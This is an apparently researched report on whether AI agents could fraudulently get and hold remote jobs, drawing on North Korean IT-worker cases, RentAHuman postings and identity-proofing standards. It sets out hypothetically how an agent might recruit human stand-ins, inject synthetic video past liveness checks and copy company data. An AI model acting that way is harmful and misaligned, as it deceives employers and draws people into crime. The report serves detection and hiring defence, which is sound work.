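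The closest test of whether an agent can meet colleagues' expectations is a simulation called ORGWorld. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that the simulation put 18 models through nine-hour workdays in 56 imaginary companies. Each company had nine workplace systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. New requests could arrive while the agent was busy with a larger project. The agent passed only if it did everything required and nothing prohibited.

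Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days, or 69.6 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 percent, and 13 of the models passed fewer than 20 percent. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failure about one time in six. The rule for passing a day is stricter than the standard in most jobs, since few people are fired for forgetting one request. Without results for human workers, it is hard to say how far behind the agents are. But the test was easier than a real job in one respect, because the simulated colleagues had no reason to wonder whether the new employee was real.

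### A trial that would settle the question

Software can write and tailor applications, fill in forms, pass many coding tests and complete much well-specified programming. It could plausibly get through an automated interview, and perhaps occasionally a live one, but the only reported success is Makelainen's poorly documented experiment. It could also plausibly keep a job, at least an undemanding one, for months without help, but the available tests cover only separate tasks and single simulated days.

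A company could test whether software alone can win and keep a remote job by letting agents compete for a real vacancy. Its recruiters and managers would agree beforehand that some applicants over the coming year might be software, without knowing which. The organizers would handle the documents, laptop and payroll account, so that an agent didn't fail only because it had no body. Any agent that won the job would do it for three months alongside human hires in similar positions, and the organizers would record each time a person had to step in. The company should add a position for the agent so that no genuine applicant loses a job to the experiment.

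The trial would need to record how far each agent got in the hiring process, as well as any job offers. If agents did exactly as well as the Nisos cell, they would still have about a 70 percent chance of getting no offer from 100 interviews, and the organizers might wrongly conclude that the agents were useless. Interviewers who had been warned would also be more suspicious than usual, so a success would be stronger evidence than a failure.

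The most important measure would be how often a person had to intervene. An agent that kept the job for three months without any intervention would show that software can do it alone. If someone had to intervene every week, the fraud would still need a person to run it, even if that person could manage many such jobs at once.

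## Whether an AI agent can get people to do what it cannot

Outside such a trial, an agent would have to find people to do whatever requires a body, a legal identity or a bank account. North Korean teams regularly recruit such people, but nobody has publicly documented an AI agent recruiting a helper to get itself a job. The best available evidence comes from the schemes run by humans and from a new website where agents can hire people for errands.

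### The steps that need a person

Alexander Travis, a soldier stationed in Georgia, and two Californians, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, lent their identities to overseas IT workers who had contacted them. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the workers wrote résumés in the men's names with invented experience. The men helped the workers get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Employers sent laptops to the men's homes and paid wages into bank accounts in their names. Travis and Salazar went to the drug tests themselves, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement.

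A remote job in the United States can involve at least six steps that software can't complete alone:

| Step | What it requires | Who does it in the North Korean schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Showing original identity documents | A physical document and a face that matches it | A helper with genuine documents, or someone using forged or stolen ones |
| Receiving the laptop | Someone to take in the parcel and connect the machine | A facilitator at a US address |
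| Taking a drug test or giving fingerprints | A body | The person who lent the identity, or a stand-in |
| Meeting someone in person | A body | A paid stand-in |
| Receiving wages | An account holder whom the bank has identified | A facilitator, sometimes through a shell company |
| Being taxed | A real person's name and tax number | The person whose identity the worker uses, sometimes without knowing it |

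Finding one person for all of these steps is probably easier than finding a different person for each. The face at a document check should match the photo, and the fingerprints should belong to the same person. A helper who lends his own identity meets both requirements, so an agent wouldn't need a forged document or a deepfake. In March 2023, for example, a Maryland man named Vong showed his driver's license and US passport to the chief executive of a Virginia company during an online interview. The Justice Department says the company hired him to work on a Federal Aviation Administration contract, and the agency authorized him to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems. He then installed software that let someone in China use his laptop.

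Such a helper wouldn't need to know anything about programming. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) describes accomplices who appear on camera while the North Korean worker blames technical difficulties and moves the substantive discussion to a phone call or a chat. An agent could write the chat messages while a person appeared on camera.

A front company can remove some of the steps. Erick Prince of New York used his firm, Taggcar, to supply supposedly "certified" IT workers to American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. A client pays the contractor's invoice and may leave it to the contractor to vet the workers. An agent that found one person willing to register a company and open its bank account might therefore need little other human help.

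According to the FBI, some American facilitators also help buy web services, including AI models. This help would matter more to an agent than to a human worker, because an agent running without its developer's or a user's support would need someone to pay for its computing, or money of its own, before it earned its first wage.

### How much the helpers cost

Facilitators have usually worked for a small share of the wages. Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville, received $15,100, about 6 percent of the more than $250,000 his scheme earned. Prince received $89,000, about 9 percent of the wages in his case. Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four other facilitators shared nearly $700,000, about 14 percent of more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Christina Chapman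 charged about one percent. The Nisos cell, by contrast, probably paid half the salary to Americans who acted as the employee.

Travis received at least $51,397, but Salazar got only about $4,500 and Phagnasay about $3,450. The court ordered Phagnasay to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times what he earned. The three men's forfeitures add up to roughly the $1.28 million that the employers paid in salaries, so the court seems to have held each man responsible for the wages earned in his name. A fraudster needs only to find people who, like Phagnasay, will accept a very bad deal.

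These prices for human help wouldn't stop anyone who expected a programmer's salary. They could be a bigger obstacle for an agent that had to pay in advance, although a helper might agree to wait for a share of the wages.

### What requesters wanted on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. People can post tasks through the website, and software can post them through an ordinary programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The site holds payments in escrow until the requester approves the work.

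For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 public postings active on the afternoon of February 20. Of these, 99 (32.7 percent) had come through the programmatic channels. The median price across all the postings, excluding two jokes offering about a million dollars, was $25 per worker. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents this as the price of abusive tasks.

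Each researcher separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, and their agreement was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then sorted the abusive postings into six classes:

| Class | Postings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
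| Account fraud | 8 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Representing someone else's identity | 4 | Attending job interviews as another person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following a page for $1, with up to 500 workers |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

The four identity postings are the most relevant to employment fraud. In the most explicit one, the requester wanted a native English speaker to represent a professional profile "in all interview stages and day-to-day team communications" and asked for confidentiality. The job paid $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours. It closely resembles what the Nisos cell paid its American helpers to do, except that the requester could advertise it openly on the web. A related posting from the same requester attracted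 72 applications.

Thirty hours might not be enough, however. The Nisos cell needed 285 interviews per offer. If each interview took an hour, winning one job at that rate would cost $17,100 at $60 an hour. A fluent speaker might need far fewer interviews than the cell's operatives, and even $17,100 is only about two months' pay in a $100,000 job.

None of this shows that an agent was trying to hire an impostor. The posting that Mehta and Deshkumar quote came through the web interface, which people use. They write in one passage that the identity postings came through the web interface, but in another that they came through both web and programmatic channels, so the origin of the other three is less clear.

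Posting through a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an agent was acting alone either. A person can write a script that posts tasks, or tell an agent exactly what to post. Some of the 99 postings were clearly automated. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another system asked workers to send their results to an address that works only on the machine running the software. But automatic posting doesn't show whether a person or the agent chose the goal. An agent controlling a web browser would look like a human user, so 99 is a minimum for automated postings, though fewer than 99 may have been autonomous.

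The sample also covers only a single day's listings from a site about two weeks old. Of those postings, 57 percent dated from the site's launch week, when many people were presumably trying it out. One supposedly abusive posting asked someone to meet a man at a named place in Barcelona with a cold drink. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what appears to be the same posting, in which an agent says that "my human David" wants a Pepsi. David may have just wanted a drink, or he may have been showing off his agent.

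### Whether anyone did the work

A posting can attract many applicants and still not lead to a completed job. Requesters seem to have filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer, though Mehta and Deshkumar's figures conflict. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a software company's blog post, summarizes a more damaging investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher who downloaded the site's internal data found no completed bookings, and more than 400,000 of the roughly 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Three people who said a bot had hired them admitted that they had contacted it first, and the bot's slow replies suggested that a person was writing them. This is a second-hand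 account from a company that sells its own AI products, but it is consistent with the low fill rate.

A few reports suggest that agents have really hired people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Wilkins, writing in Futurism, describes a reporter named Rogers who took several jobs on RentAHuman and was put off by an AI employer's constant messages, some sent to Rogers's work email. In December 2026 the site was still operating, advertised more than 787,000 profiles and offered to let a user's agent choose the worker. The company says in its launch statement, in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, that it is running live experiments, including a laundromat managed by AI, to learn how agents hire and pay people.

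The site therefore shows that software can advertise for human help and that people will apply. It provides little evidence that agents can manage helpers through a fraud lasting months.

### What simple screening caught

A marketplace could remove many suspicious postings before anyone saw them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that checked for certain words or for combinations such as a low price and many places. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and one of those was harmless. The rule for cheap tasks with many places caught 34 abusive postings and produced the one false alarm. A rule for requests to talk or pay outside the site caught 18. The rule for confidentiality and impersonation, which matters most for employment fraud, caught two.

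The rules would probably do worse on new postings, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the same 303 postings and counted two borderline cases as abusive only after the rules had flagged them. The totals are also inconsistent, since the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive postings but the six classes contain only 35. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful requester could avoid the rules by rewording a task. For example, someone who wanted an impostor could advertise for a "client representative" and explain the impersonation later.

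### Who is responsible when an agent gives the orders

When a human fraudster tricks someone into helping with a crime, English law calls the person who was tricked an innocent agent. In an old case that Krook recounts, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, placing responsibility on the person who had planned the act rather than the person who performed it.

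Krook argues that this may fail when an AI agent does the planning. The agent is not a legal person and, in law, has no guilty mind. If its user asked for something lawful, such as making money, the user didn't intend the crime, and the developer may not have foreseen it. A helper who knew nothing about the crime is innocent too. The law could then hold nobody responsible for the crime.

To show how large this gap is, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer or the human helper would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine are no. But five of those nine are for the AI agent, which is never liable. Including them makes the gap look wider than it is, because other parties may still be liable when the agent isn't.

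The gap is smaller still for employment fraud, because many helpers would have to know they were deceiving someone. A person could innocently agree to keep a laptop plugged in if she believed it was a genuine support job. It would be hard to take a drug test under another person's name, or spend weeks in meetings as somebody else, without realizing something was wrong. An agent could therefore hide the fraud more easily from someone who receives a parcel than from someone who impersonates the worker. Krook adds that wilful ignorance, where someone suspects a crime and avoids asking, may be enough for guilt.

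Krook analyzes UK law, but the facilitators described here were prosecuted in the US. Their main charge was usually conspiracy, which normally requires an agreement between at least two people. If an American knowingly helped an AI agent that no person was directing, prosecutors might have to charge the fraud itself instead, but the helper would face much the same legal risk.

Krook proposes holding users and helpers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for dangers that are common knowledge. This would encourage people to ask who is employing them, but it could also punish people who were thoroughly deceived. The risk of unfairness is greatest when the user is anonymous because, as Krook observes, the helper may be the only human the police can identify.

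### How an agent compares with a human recruiter

Kejia Wang managed the American side of his scheme and supervised at least five facilitators who hosted hundreds of computers. In 2023 he traveled to China twice to meet the people he was working with, including a former classmate whom he knew to be North Korean. An agent would have no such prior relationship to draw on, so it might struggle to recruit someone like Wang. But the overseas workers recruited Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay by contacting them, and the Nisos cell recruited on Reddit and Discord. Helpers like these may know a recruiter only through messages, which an agent could write.

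The helper might not know the recruiter was an AI. RentAHuman labeled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from humans, including postings made through the programmatic channels. An agent could also approach thousands of people without getting tired, though approaching more people might lead more of them to report it.

Paying a helper would be harder. Krook points out that an agent can hire through sites such as Fiverr or Upwork only if a user gives it a credit card or login. An agent acting for a fraudster would have one, but an agent acting alone would first need to earn or steal money. It could offer a share of future wages instead, but these would arrive in the helper's bank account, and the helper could keep them all.

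North Korean teams have the same problem, since they can't sue a facilitator in an American court. They still have leverage because the facilitator usually can't do the job. If he keeps the money, the work stops and so does his income. An agent would have the same leverage. The helper also has little legal protection against the agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) raises the question of whom a worker could sue if an agent didn't pay, since an agent has no legal identity and can't be a party to a contract. A helper in a fraud could hardly take that dispute to court anyway, whoever had hired him.

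The helper could also go to the authorities. In April 2026 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information that disrupts North Korea's illicit finances, far more than most facilitators earn. That reward wouldn't cover information about an agent with no connection to North Korea, but a helper who was frightened or unpaid would still have reason to talk, as the developer in India who contacted the Nisos cell's victim did.

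Prosecution deters helpers but not the people who recruit them, and this would be equally true if the recruiter were an AI agent. Kejia and Zhenxing Wang received 108 and 92 months in prison, while eight of the people indicted with them remain at large. Knoot and Prince received 18 months each, the seventh and eighth sentences of American laptop hosts in five months, but the two North Koreans indicted with Prince are also still at large. A person considering whether to host a laptop would face the same prison sentence if the recruiter were an agent.

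It is hard to say how many people these prison sentences have discouraged. The FBI still found laptops in more than 40 Texas homes that September, although some of the hosts may have started before the sentences or not understood what they were doing. The threat of prison can't deter someone who thinks the job is legitimate, so the FBI also warns people about unexpected offers to share accounts or receive packages in return for part of someone's wages.

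### A cost and a point of detection

A fraudster using an AI agent can recruit and pay human helpers much as the North Koreans do, so the need for human help is not a firm barrier. It is a more serious obstacle for an agent acting entirely alone, mainly because the agent would need money and trust at the start. In either case, each helper leaves evidence that an agent working only online would not leave.

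Some of this evidence is in account records. In a joint alert in July 2026, the FBI told freelance platforms to watch for several accounts opened with the same identity document, and for payment accounts in a different name from the worker's. Tax records can also reveal a stolen identity. Knoot's victims sent laptops to "Andrew M.", and most or all of the wages were recorded for tax and Social Security under the real Andrew M.'s name. The FBI advises people who receive a tax form for a job they never held to contact the employer and the bureau. This wouldn't help with someone like Vong, who lent his own identity and would expect the form.

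Investigators also find physical evidence, as in October 2024, when they searched eight locations in the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. One search can therefore expose many jobs, including jobs at companies that had noticed nothing wrong.

Helpers tend to give a scheme away late. The Wang searches took place about six months after an overseas conspirator last accessed export-controlled files at a California defense contractor. The FBI searched Knoot's home after he had been hosting laptops for about a year. By then the employers had paid more than $250,000 in wages, and they later spent more than $500,000 on audits and repairs. An AI agent trying to get a company's data rather than a salary could copy it in its first week, long before a tax form or a neighbor's suspicion led anyone to the helper's house.

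## Which checks before hiring would detect an AI agent

If an employer detects an AI agent before giving it an account, the agent can't use that account to copy company data. But most hiring checks test whether an identity is real and belongs to the person presenting it, and few test who will do the work. A check may therefore stop an agent without human help but miss one with a stand-in, a hired person who shows her face and documents while the agent writes the messages and code.

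| Check | Agent with no person behind it | Agent with a hired stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Matching details against databases | Passes with a stolen identity | Passes |
| Photograph of an identity document | May pass with a forgery | Passes with the stand-in's own document |
| Liveness check | Passes only by injecting false video | Passes |
| Gestures in a live interview | Increasingly likely to pass | Passes |
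| Technical questions in a live interview | May pass | Fails if the stand-in can't get answers from the agent |
| Independent contact with past employers | Fails if the work history is invented | Fails if the work history is invented |
| Attendance in person | Fails | Passes, unless the stand-in has to show the skills |

### Documents and databases

The US standard for identity proofing is NIST SP 800-63-4, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its volume on proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into three steps. The checker collects enough details to single out one person, confirms that the details and documents are genuine, and then confirms that they belong to the applicant.

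An employer that only looks up a name, date of birth and Social Security number does not check whether the applicant is the person those details belong to. Christina Chapman's customers used the identities of 68 real Americans, so a lookup would have found genuine records, as it would if an AI agent submitted the same details.

Employers can also check how long an applicant has had his contact details. Fortune (2025) describes an applicant whose email address and phone number had been linked to his name for only a few weeks, whereas most people's go back years. He also had surprisingly few LinkedIn connections for someone with a long career in technology. Checking the age of contact details is inexpensive and could expose an agent using a newly created persona. It wouldn't expose a stand-in who lends a phone number she has had for years, and it would cast suspicion on an honest applicant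 who has just moved to the country.

A photograph of a passport or driver's license is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic fake documents for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues also tested whether publicly available AI models could detect synthetic identity cards of a kind the models had not seen before. Even the strongest models accepted more than 25 percent of the fakes at settings chosen to favor security. Commercial products may do better, but an employer shouldn't assume so without seeing test results.

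Many passports also contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed, which a forger can't reproduce by copying how the document looks. Reading the chip would expose the $15 forgery. But reading it requires suitable equipment, many remote hiring processes can't do it, and criminals can sometimes relay the signal from a genuine chip elsewhere. It also wouldn't have caught Vong, the Maryland man who lent his identity, because he showed his employer his own real passport.

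### Liveness checks and injected video

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and usually compares their face with the photo on their ID. The software may look for depth and natural movement, or flash colors on the applicant's screen and check how they reflect off the skin.

There are two main ways to cheat. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a mask or another screen in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, false video replaces the camera's output before it reaches the checking software, so nothing has to be in front of a camera.

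An agent with no person behind it can't hold a mask up to a camera, so it can only inject video. A check that reliably rejected injected video would stop every such agent, however convincing its synthetic face. The software must verify that the video came from a physical camera on a device nobody has tampered with. It can also look for traces of AI generation, but those will likely become fainter as generators improve.

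NIST added controls against injection and forged media in the latest revision of its standard. iProov (2025), which sells liveness checks and so benefits from the claim, says that most products can handle basic presentation attacks but very few can detect a replaced video stream. Biometric Update reports that a series of tests called RIVR also found that liveness detection varied widely in effectiveness, although it performed better than document validation.

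A person standing in for an AI agent passes any liveness check because she is really in front of the camera. If she is lending her own identity, her face also matches the identity document. She needs to do this only once, and then the agent can take over.

### Questions and gestures in a live interview

Interviewers have long asked suspicious candidates to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of the face, which used to confuse face-swapping software. Echizen, a professor of information security in Japan, says in Asia Today's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces… Infiltrating Japanese IT Company Interviews* (2026) that the software has improved so much that these gestures no longer reveal most fakes to the naked eye. He recommends combining professional conversation with several kinds of authentication.

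Interviewers still encounter crude fakes. SETN's *嘴形對不上還講怪敬語！日本CEO抓包「AI線上面試」 驚爆北韓駭客陰謀* (2026) recounts how the chief executive of KOWRO, a Japanese AI entertainment company, interviewed a man in September 2026 who claimed nine years' experience in web development. He answered fluently, but his lips were completely out of sync with his voice. He blamed the network, then used a strange, ungrammatical form of Japanese, and the executive ended the call. Such cases are a poor guide to how often interviewers detect fakes, because nobody reports the ones they miss.

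Comparing one interview with the next may work better than examining either closely. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* describes "Ivan X", who applied to Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting fake voices and video. Eight days after his first interview, he applied for the same job again through a different recruiter. Pindrop already suspected him and gave him a second video interview, in which he looked like a different person. He dropped the call and rejoined with a better fake face. Comparing interviews can also expose a scheme that sends a different stand-in to each one.

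Echizen's first recommendation, professional conversation, makes sense against an impostor who lacks the skills of the person he is imitating. It is weaker against an agent, because agents are strongest in technical knowledge. It is more useful against an unskilled stand-in, such as Jasmine, the beginner whom a North Korean group trained to take its calls. A stand-in like her would have to get the agent's answers from a screen or an earpiece while seeming to think of them herself, as Joseph tried to do with Nisos. Few interviewers could be sure of noticing that on a video call.

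Questions about shared memories are harder for any impostor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes how a Ferrari executive stopped a caller impersonating a senior colleague by asking about something only the executive and that colleague would know. An employer has no shared history with a new applicant, but a referee or former colleague does.

### How often people and software miss a fake

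In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) recorded people's judgments, brain activity and eye movements in response to real videos, deepfakes and genuine videos of look-alikes. Participants accepted 26.68 percent of the deepfakes as authentic, and 31.94 percent when the videos showed people they knew well, mostly celebrities. Yet they recognized look-alikes 95.24 percent of the time. The researchers found no significant difference in brain activity or gaze between real and fake videos, so interviewers have little reason to trust a gut feeling.

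The conditions were very different from a job interview. The clips had no sound, so participants couldn't notice a mismatch between lips and voice, but they could take as long as they liked and didn't have to hold a conversation while watching. Many of the fakes came from Celeb-DF, a collection several years old, and newer fakes are probably harder to spot. An interviewer has also never seen the applicant before, so the skill participants used to spot the look-alikes wouldn't help.

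Four general-purpose AI models did worse than people when Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested them on 100 still images in *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*. GPT-4o, the best of the four, recognized 23 of 30 face swaps and similar manipulations, but failed to accept 5 of 30 real photographs as real. Grok 3 recognized none of the 30 manipulations. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

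Specialized detectors do well on standard test collections, but those collections contain few videos that resemble a job interview. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection published between 2017 and 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71 percent dealt mainly with fake videos of public figures and none with real-time fakes. None of 13 widely used benchmarks tested real-time conditions. The classification relied on keywords and covered few security conferences, so it may have missed relevant work, but a dozen more papers wouldn't change the proportions much.

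Real-time video is a different problem because conferencing services compress it heavily. Ho and colleagues point out that compression can erase the flicker, blurred edges and other traces that detectors learn to recognize. A vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy is therefore of little use unless the vendor says which fakes it tested, over what kind of connection, and how many real people the detector wrongly flagged.

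### The Tokyo interview

In March 2026, an IT company in Tokyo interviewed a man online whose résumé described him as a native Japanese speaker. He spoke Japanese poorly and said he had been born and raised in the United States. He wanted to work entirely from abroad. When the interviewer explained that employees had to commute to the office, he excused himself and left, about two minutes into the interview.

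The interviewer grew suspicious and opened a social media page listed on the résumé. It belonged to Kenbun Yoshii, the chief executive of another IT company, whose education and career matched the résumé. Yoshii watched the interview recording and concluded that someone had used AI to copy his face from public photographs and videos. After he posted about it, many people wrote to say that an applicant with the same name had approached their companies too. Asia Today reports that the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun then had three organizations analyze the recording. All three thought it might be a deepfake, with varying confidence. The signs included an unnatural hairline, eyes that briefly slipped out of place and lips that didn't match the voice. The methods resemble North Korean ones, but nobody has definitively tied the case to North Korea, according to the AI Incident Database's *Purported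 Deepfake Applicant Reportedly Impersonated Tokyo IT Executive Kenbun Yoshii*.

Ho and colleagues use the case to argue that preventing deception is different from spotting synthetic media. The experts identified the fake face only after the applicant had gone. A requirement he couldn't or wouldn't meet ended the attempt, and a look at the real person's page exposed the false identity. Even a perfect detector can fail to prevent fraud if its warning comes too late or the person who receives it does nothing. CybersecAsia describes an interviewer named Rebholz who felt "95% sure" that he was talking to a deepfake but hesitated to say so, because he might be rejecting a real person who looked unusual on camera.

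Ho and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many attacks a defense stops before the victim acts, and how many honest interactions it leaves undisturbed. By this measure, a weak detector with a good follow-up procedure might do better than an excellent detector whose warnings people ignore. The proposal is sensible, but they acknowledge that it is untested. Raza worked on both this proposal and the survey of detection papers, so the two are not independent.

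The Tokyo case supports the argument less well than it first appears. The company was describing the job and had not asked the man to prove who he was. An honest applicant who wanted to work from abroad would have left too, so his departure wasn't good evidence of fraud. A fully remote company could not have required him to come to the office, and it is unknown whether one would have hired him. Still, the case illustrates why attendance is a strong check against software, because the applicant would have had to turn up at the office however good the synthetic video became.

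### Referees and past employers

Employers often call a referee on the number the applicant supplies, but in the Nisos cell that number could lead to another operative. An AI agent could also answer the phone as its own former manager. An employer can check independently by finding the past employer's number without the applicant's help, calling the switchboard or personnel office, and asking whether the applicant worked there.

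Contacting the employers listed on a résumé is one of the few remote checks that could catch a stand-in who lends their own identity. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay lent their names to résumés with invented experience. Their identity documents would pass inspection, but a software company listed on one of those résumés would have no record of the man named on it. The same check could catch an AI agent that uses a stand-in, unless the agent finds someone with a real career in the field, who would probably cost more.

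To catch an applicant who has stolen the identity of someone with a real career, the employer has to contact that person, through a company website or a long-established profile, and ask whether they applied. In the Tokyo case, Yoshii's past employers could have truthfully confirmed every job on the résumé, but Yoshii himself would have exposed the fraud at once. Genuine applicants will find this check mildly annoying.

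Contacting employers independently takes time, and some honest applicants' work histories are hard to confirm. A former employer may have closed or refuse to comment. Freelancers have clients instead of employers, so an impostor can claim to have freelanced to avoid naming an employer. It is hard to contact an applicant's current employer without revealing that she is looking for another job.

### Attendance in person

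Requiring candidates to appear in person stops an AI agent that has no human helper, however capable the agent becomes. It doesn't reliably stop human stand-ins, and the July 2026 alert from the FBI and its partners already describes people who meet employers on a North Korean worker's behalf.

An in-person meeting is much harder to pass if the applicant has to do some of the work there. An employer could ask her to bring her documents, compare her face with the recordings of earlier interviews, and then spend an hour with her fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program. If the computer had no outside connection, an agent couldn't help her. The agent would have to hire a competent programmer who was willing to risk prison for a job she could probably get herself.

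A skilled person could still pass the test and then let an agent do the job through her account. Checks before hiring can't detect this, because they can only establish that a particular person exists, has the skills and wants the job.

### Which assurance level suits which job

The NIST standard defines three identity assurance levels, each stricter than the last. Temoshok and colleagues wrote the levels for services that give people online accounts and did not assign them to jobs. NIST advises organizations to choose a level based on the harm a compromised account could do, then adjust it for risks the checks themselves create, such as turning away people who should pass. The last column of the table is only a suggestion for how to apply that reasoning to hiring.

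| Level | What it requires | Attacks it is designed to limit | Jobs it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details validated against reliable records, and some confirmation that they belong to the applicant | Automated mass enrollment, invented identities | Freelancers who deliver files and get no internal access |
| 2 | More evidence and stricter confirmation that the applicant is its rightful owner, remotely or on site | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple social engineering | Most remote employees |
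| 3 | An on-site session with a trained person, and at least one biometric such as a face image or fingerprint | Advanced forgery and theft | Staff who administer systems, release software, move money or can read large customer databases |

Level 3 would stop an agent with no person behind it, because someone has to attend. Level 2 would stop one only if its remote version rejected injected video. Level 3 may also be less burdensome than it sounds, because the trained person can appear on the screen of a supervised kiosk. An applicant in Montana might not have to fly to headquarters in New York.

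But someone who lends his own identity, as Phagnasay did, could pass all three levels because he is who he claims to be. An employer that adopts level 3 still needs to check the work history and skills of the person who attends.

### Why most flagged applicants may be honest

Automated checks can wrongly flag many people when fraud is rare. Suppose that 1 applicant in 343 is fraudulent, though nobody has established the true rate, and that a detector catches 95 percent of fraudulent applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. On average, it would wrongly flag 18 honest applicants for every fraudulent one it caught.

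Among 34,300 applicants, 100 would be fraudulent and 34,200 honest. The detector would flag 95 of the fraudulent applicants and 1,710 of the honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,805 flagged applicants, or about 5 percent, would be fraudulent. A recruiter who rejected everyone the detector flagged would turn away 18 honest applicants for every fraudulent one.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. Pindrop found that roughly 100 of 827 applicants for one developer job used fake identities, according to another Fortune article (2025). This was a single vacancy at a company that sells detection tools, so the rate may be far from typical. The table shows how the same detector would perform at this rate and at two lower ones.

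| Fraudulent applicants | Fraudulent applicants flagged, out of 100 | Honest applicants flagged alongside them | Share of flagged applicants who are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 343 | 95 | 1,710 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100 in 827 | 95 | 36 | 72% |

A flag at the lower rates justifies checking further but not rejecting the applicant. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag about 90 fraudulent and 86 honest applicants again in the 1-in-343 example, so just over half of those flagged twice would be fraudulent. But the errors may not be independent. A cheap webcam could make an honest applicant fail two video checks, so the second check should be of another kind, such as a call to a past employer.

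Ho and colleagues suggest reserving demanding checks for the most important decisions, partly because attacks may be more common there. In hiring, though, fraudulent applicants could be rarer among finalists than among interviewees, since the Nisos cell failed nearly all its interviews. Checking only finalists would still greatly reduce the number of honest applicants falsely accused.

### Credentials that prove someone is a person

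A personhood credential would prove that an account belongs to a human without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it, then put a cryptographic key on her phone. When a website required proof, the phone would show mathematically that it held a valid key without disclosing her name or which key it was. The website would see the same code for her each time, so she couldn't open a hundred accounts there. Other websites would see different codes, so they couldn't combine their records to track her.

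An agent couldn't obtain such a credential by itself if the issuer checked people in person. A job board that required one could also limit each person to a reasonable number of applications, which would have been a serious problem for the Nisos cell. The anonymity would be useful during applications, since an applicant may not want to give her passport to every company that advertises a job. It would be much less useful once a company wanted to hire her, since the company must know her name to pay her and report her wages.

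The main objection is that a real person can lend or sell a credential. People already rent out their freelance accounts, faces and bank accounts to North Korean workers, and an anonymous credential might seem less risky to part with than a passport. An issuer could require a fresh face scan each time someone used the credential, but a willing seller would provide one. A strict limit of one credential per person should still make large-scale fraud more expensive, because each additional account would need another seller, but it would do little to stop an agent applying for a single job.

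Personhood credentials also don't prevent fraud by people acting for themselves. Each of the 22 operatives in the Nisos cell was a person and could have honestly qualified for a credential if an issuer was willing to serve North Koreans.

### What strict checks cost honest applicants

Some honest people can't pass strict identity checks. Their documents may have expired, their name may have changed after a marriage, or their phone may be too old to run the liveness software. Temoshok and colleagues allow trained referees to decide such cases individually, and allow other people to vouch for an applicant. An employer that relies on an automated check alone will reject good candidates and may never find out why they failed.

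False alarms are also more likely for some applicants than others. Odd grammar, long pauses and a reluctance to appear on camera are warning signs in this kind of fraud, but they are also common among people interviewing in a second language. Facial paralysis or a speech impairment can be mistaken for a faulty deepfake.

An interviewer who demands extra proof only from applicants who seem foreign may break the law. US law forbids discrimination by national origin, and an employer verifying someone's permission to work may not insist on particular documents because of where the person appears to come from. US law also requires reasonable accommodation for disabilities. The safest approach is to use the same check for all applicants at the same stage for the same job, and to offer an alternative to those who can't complete it.

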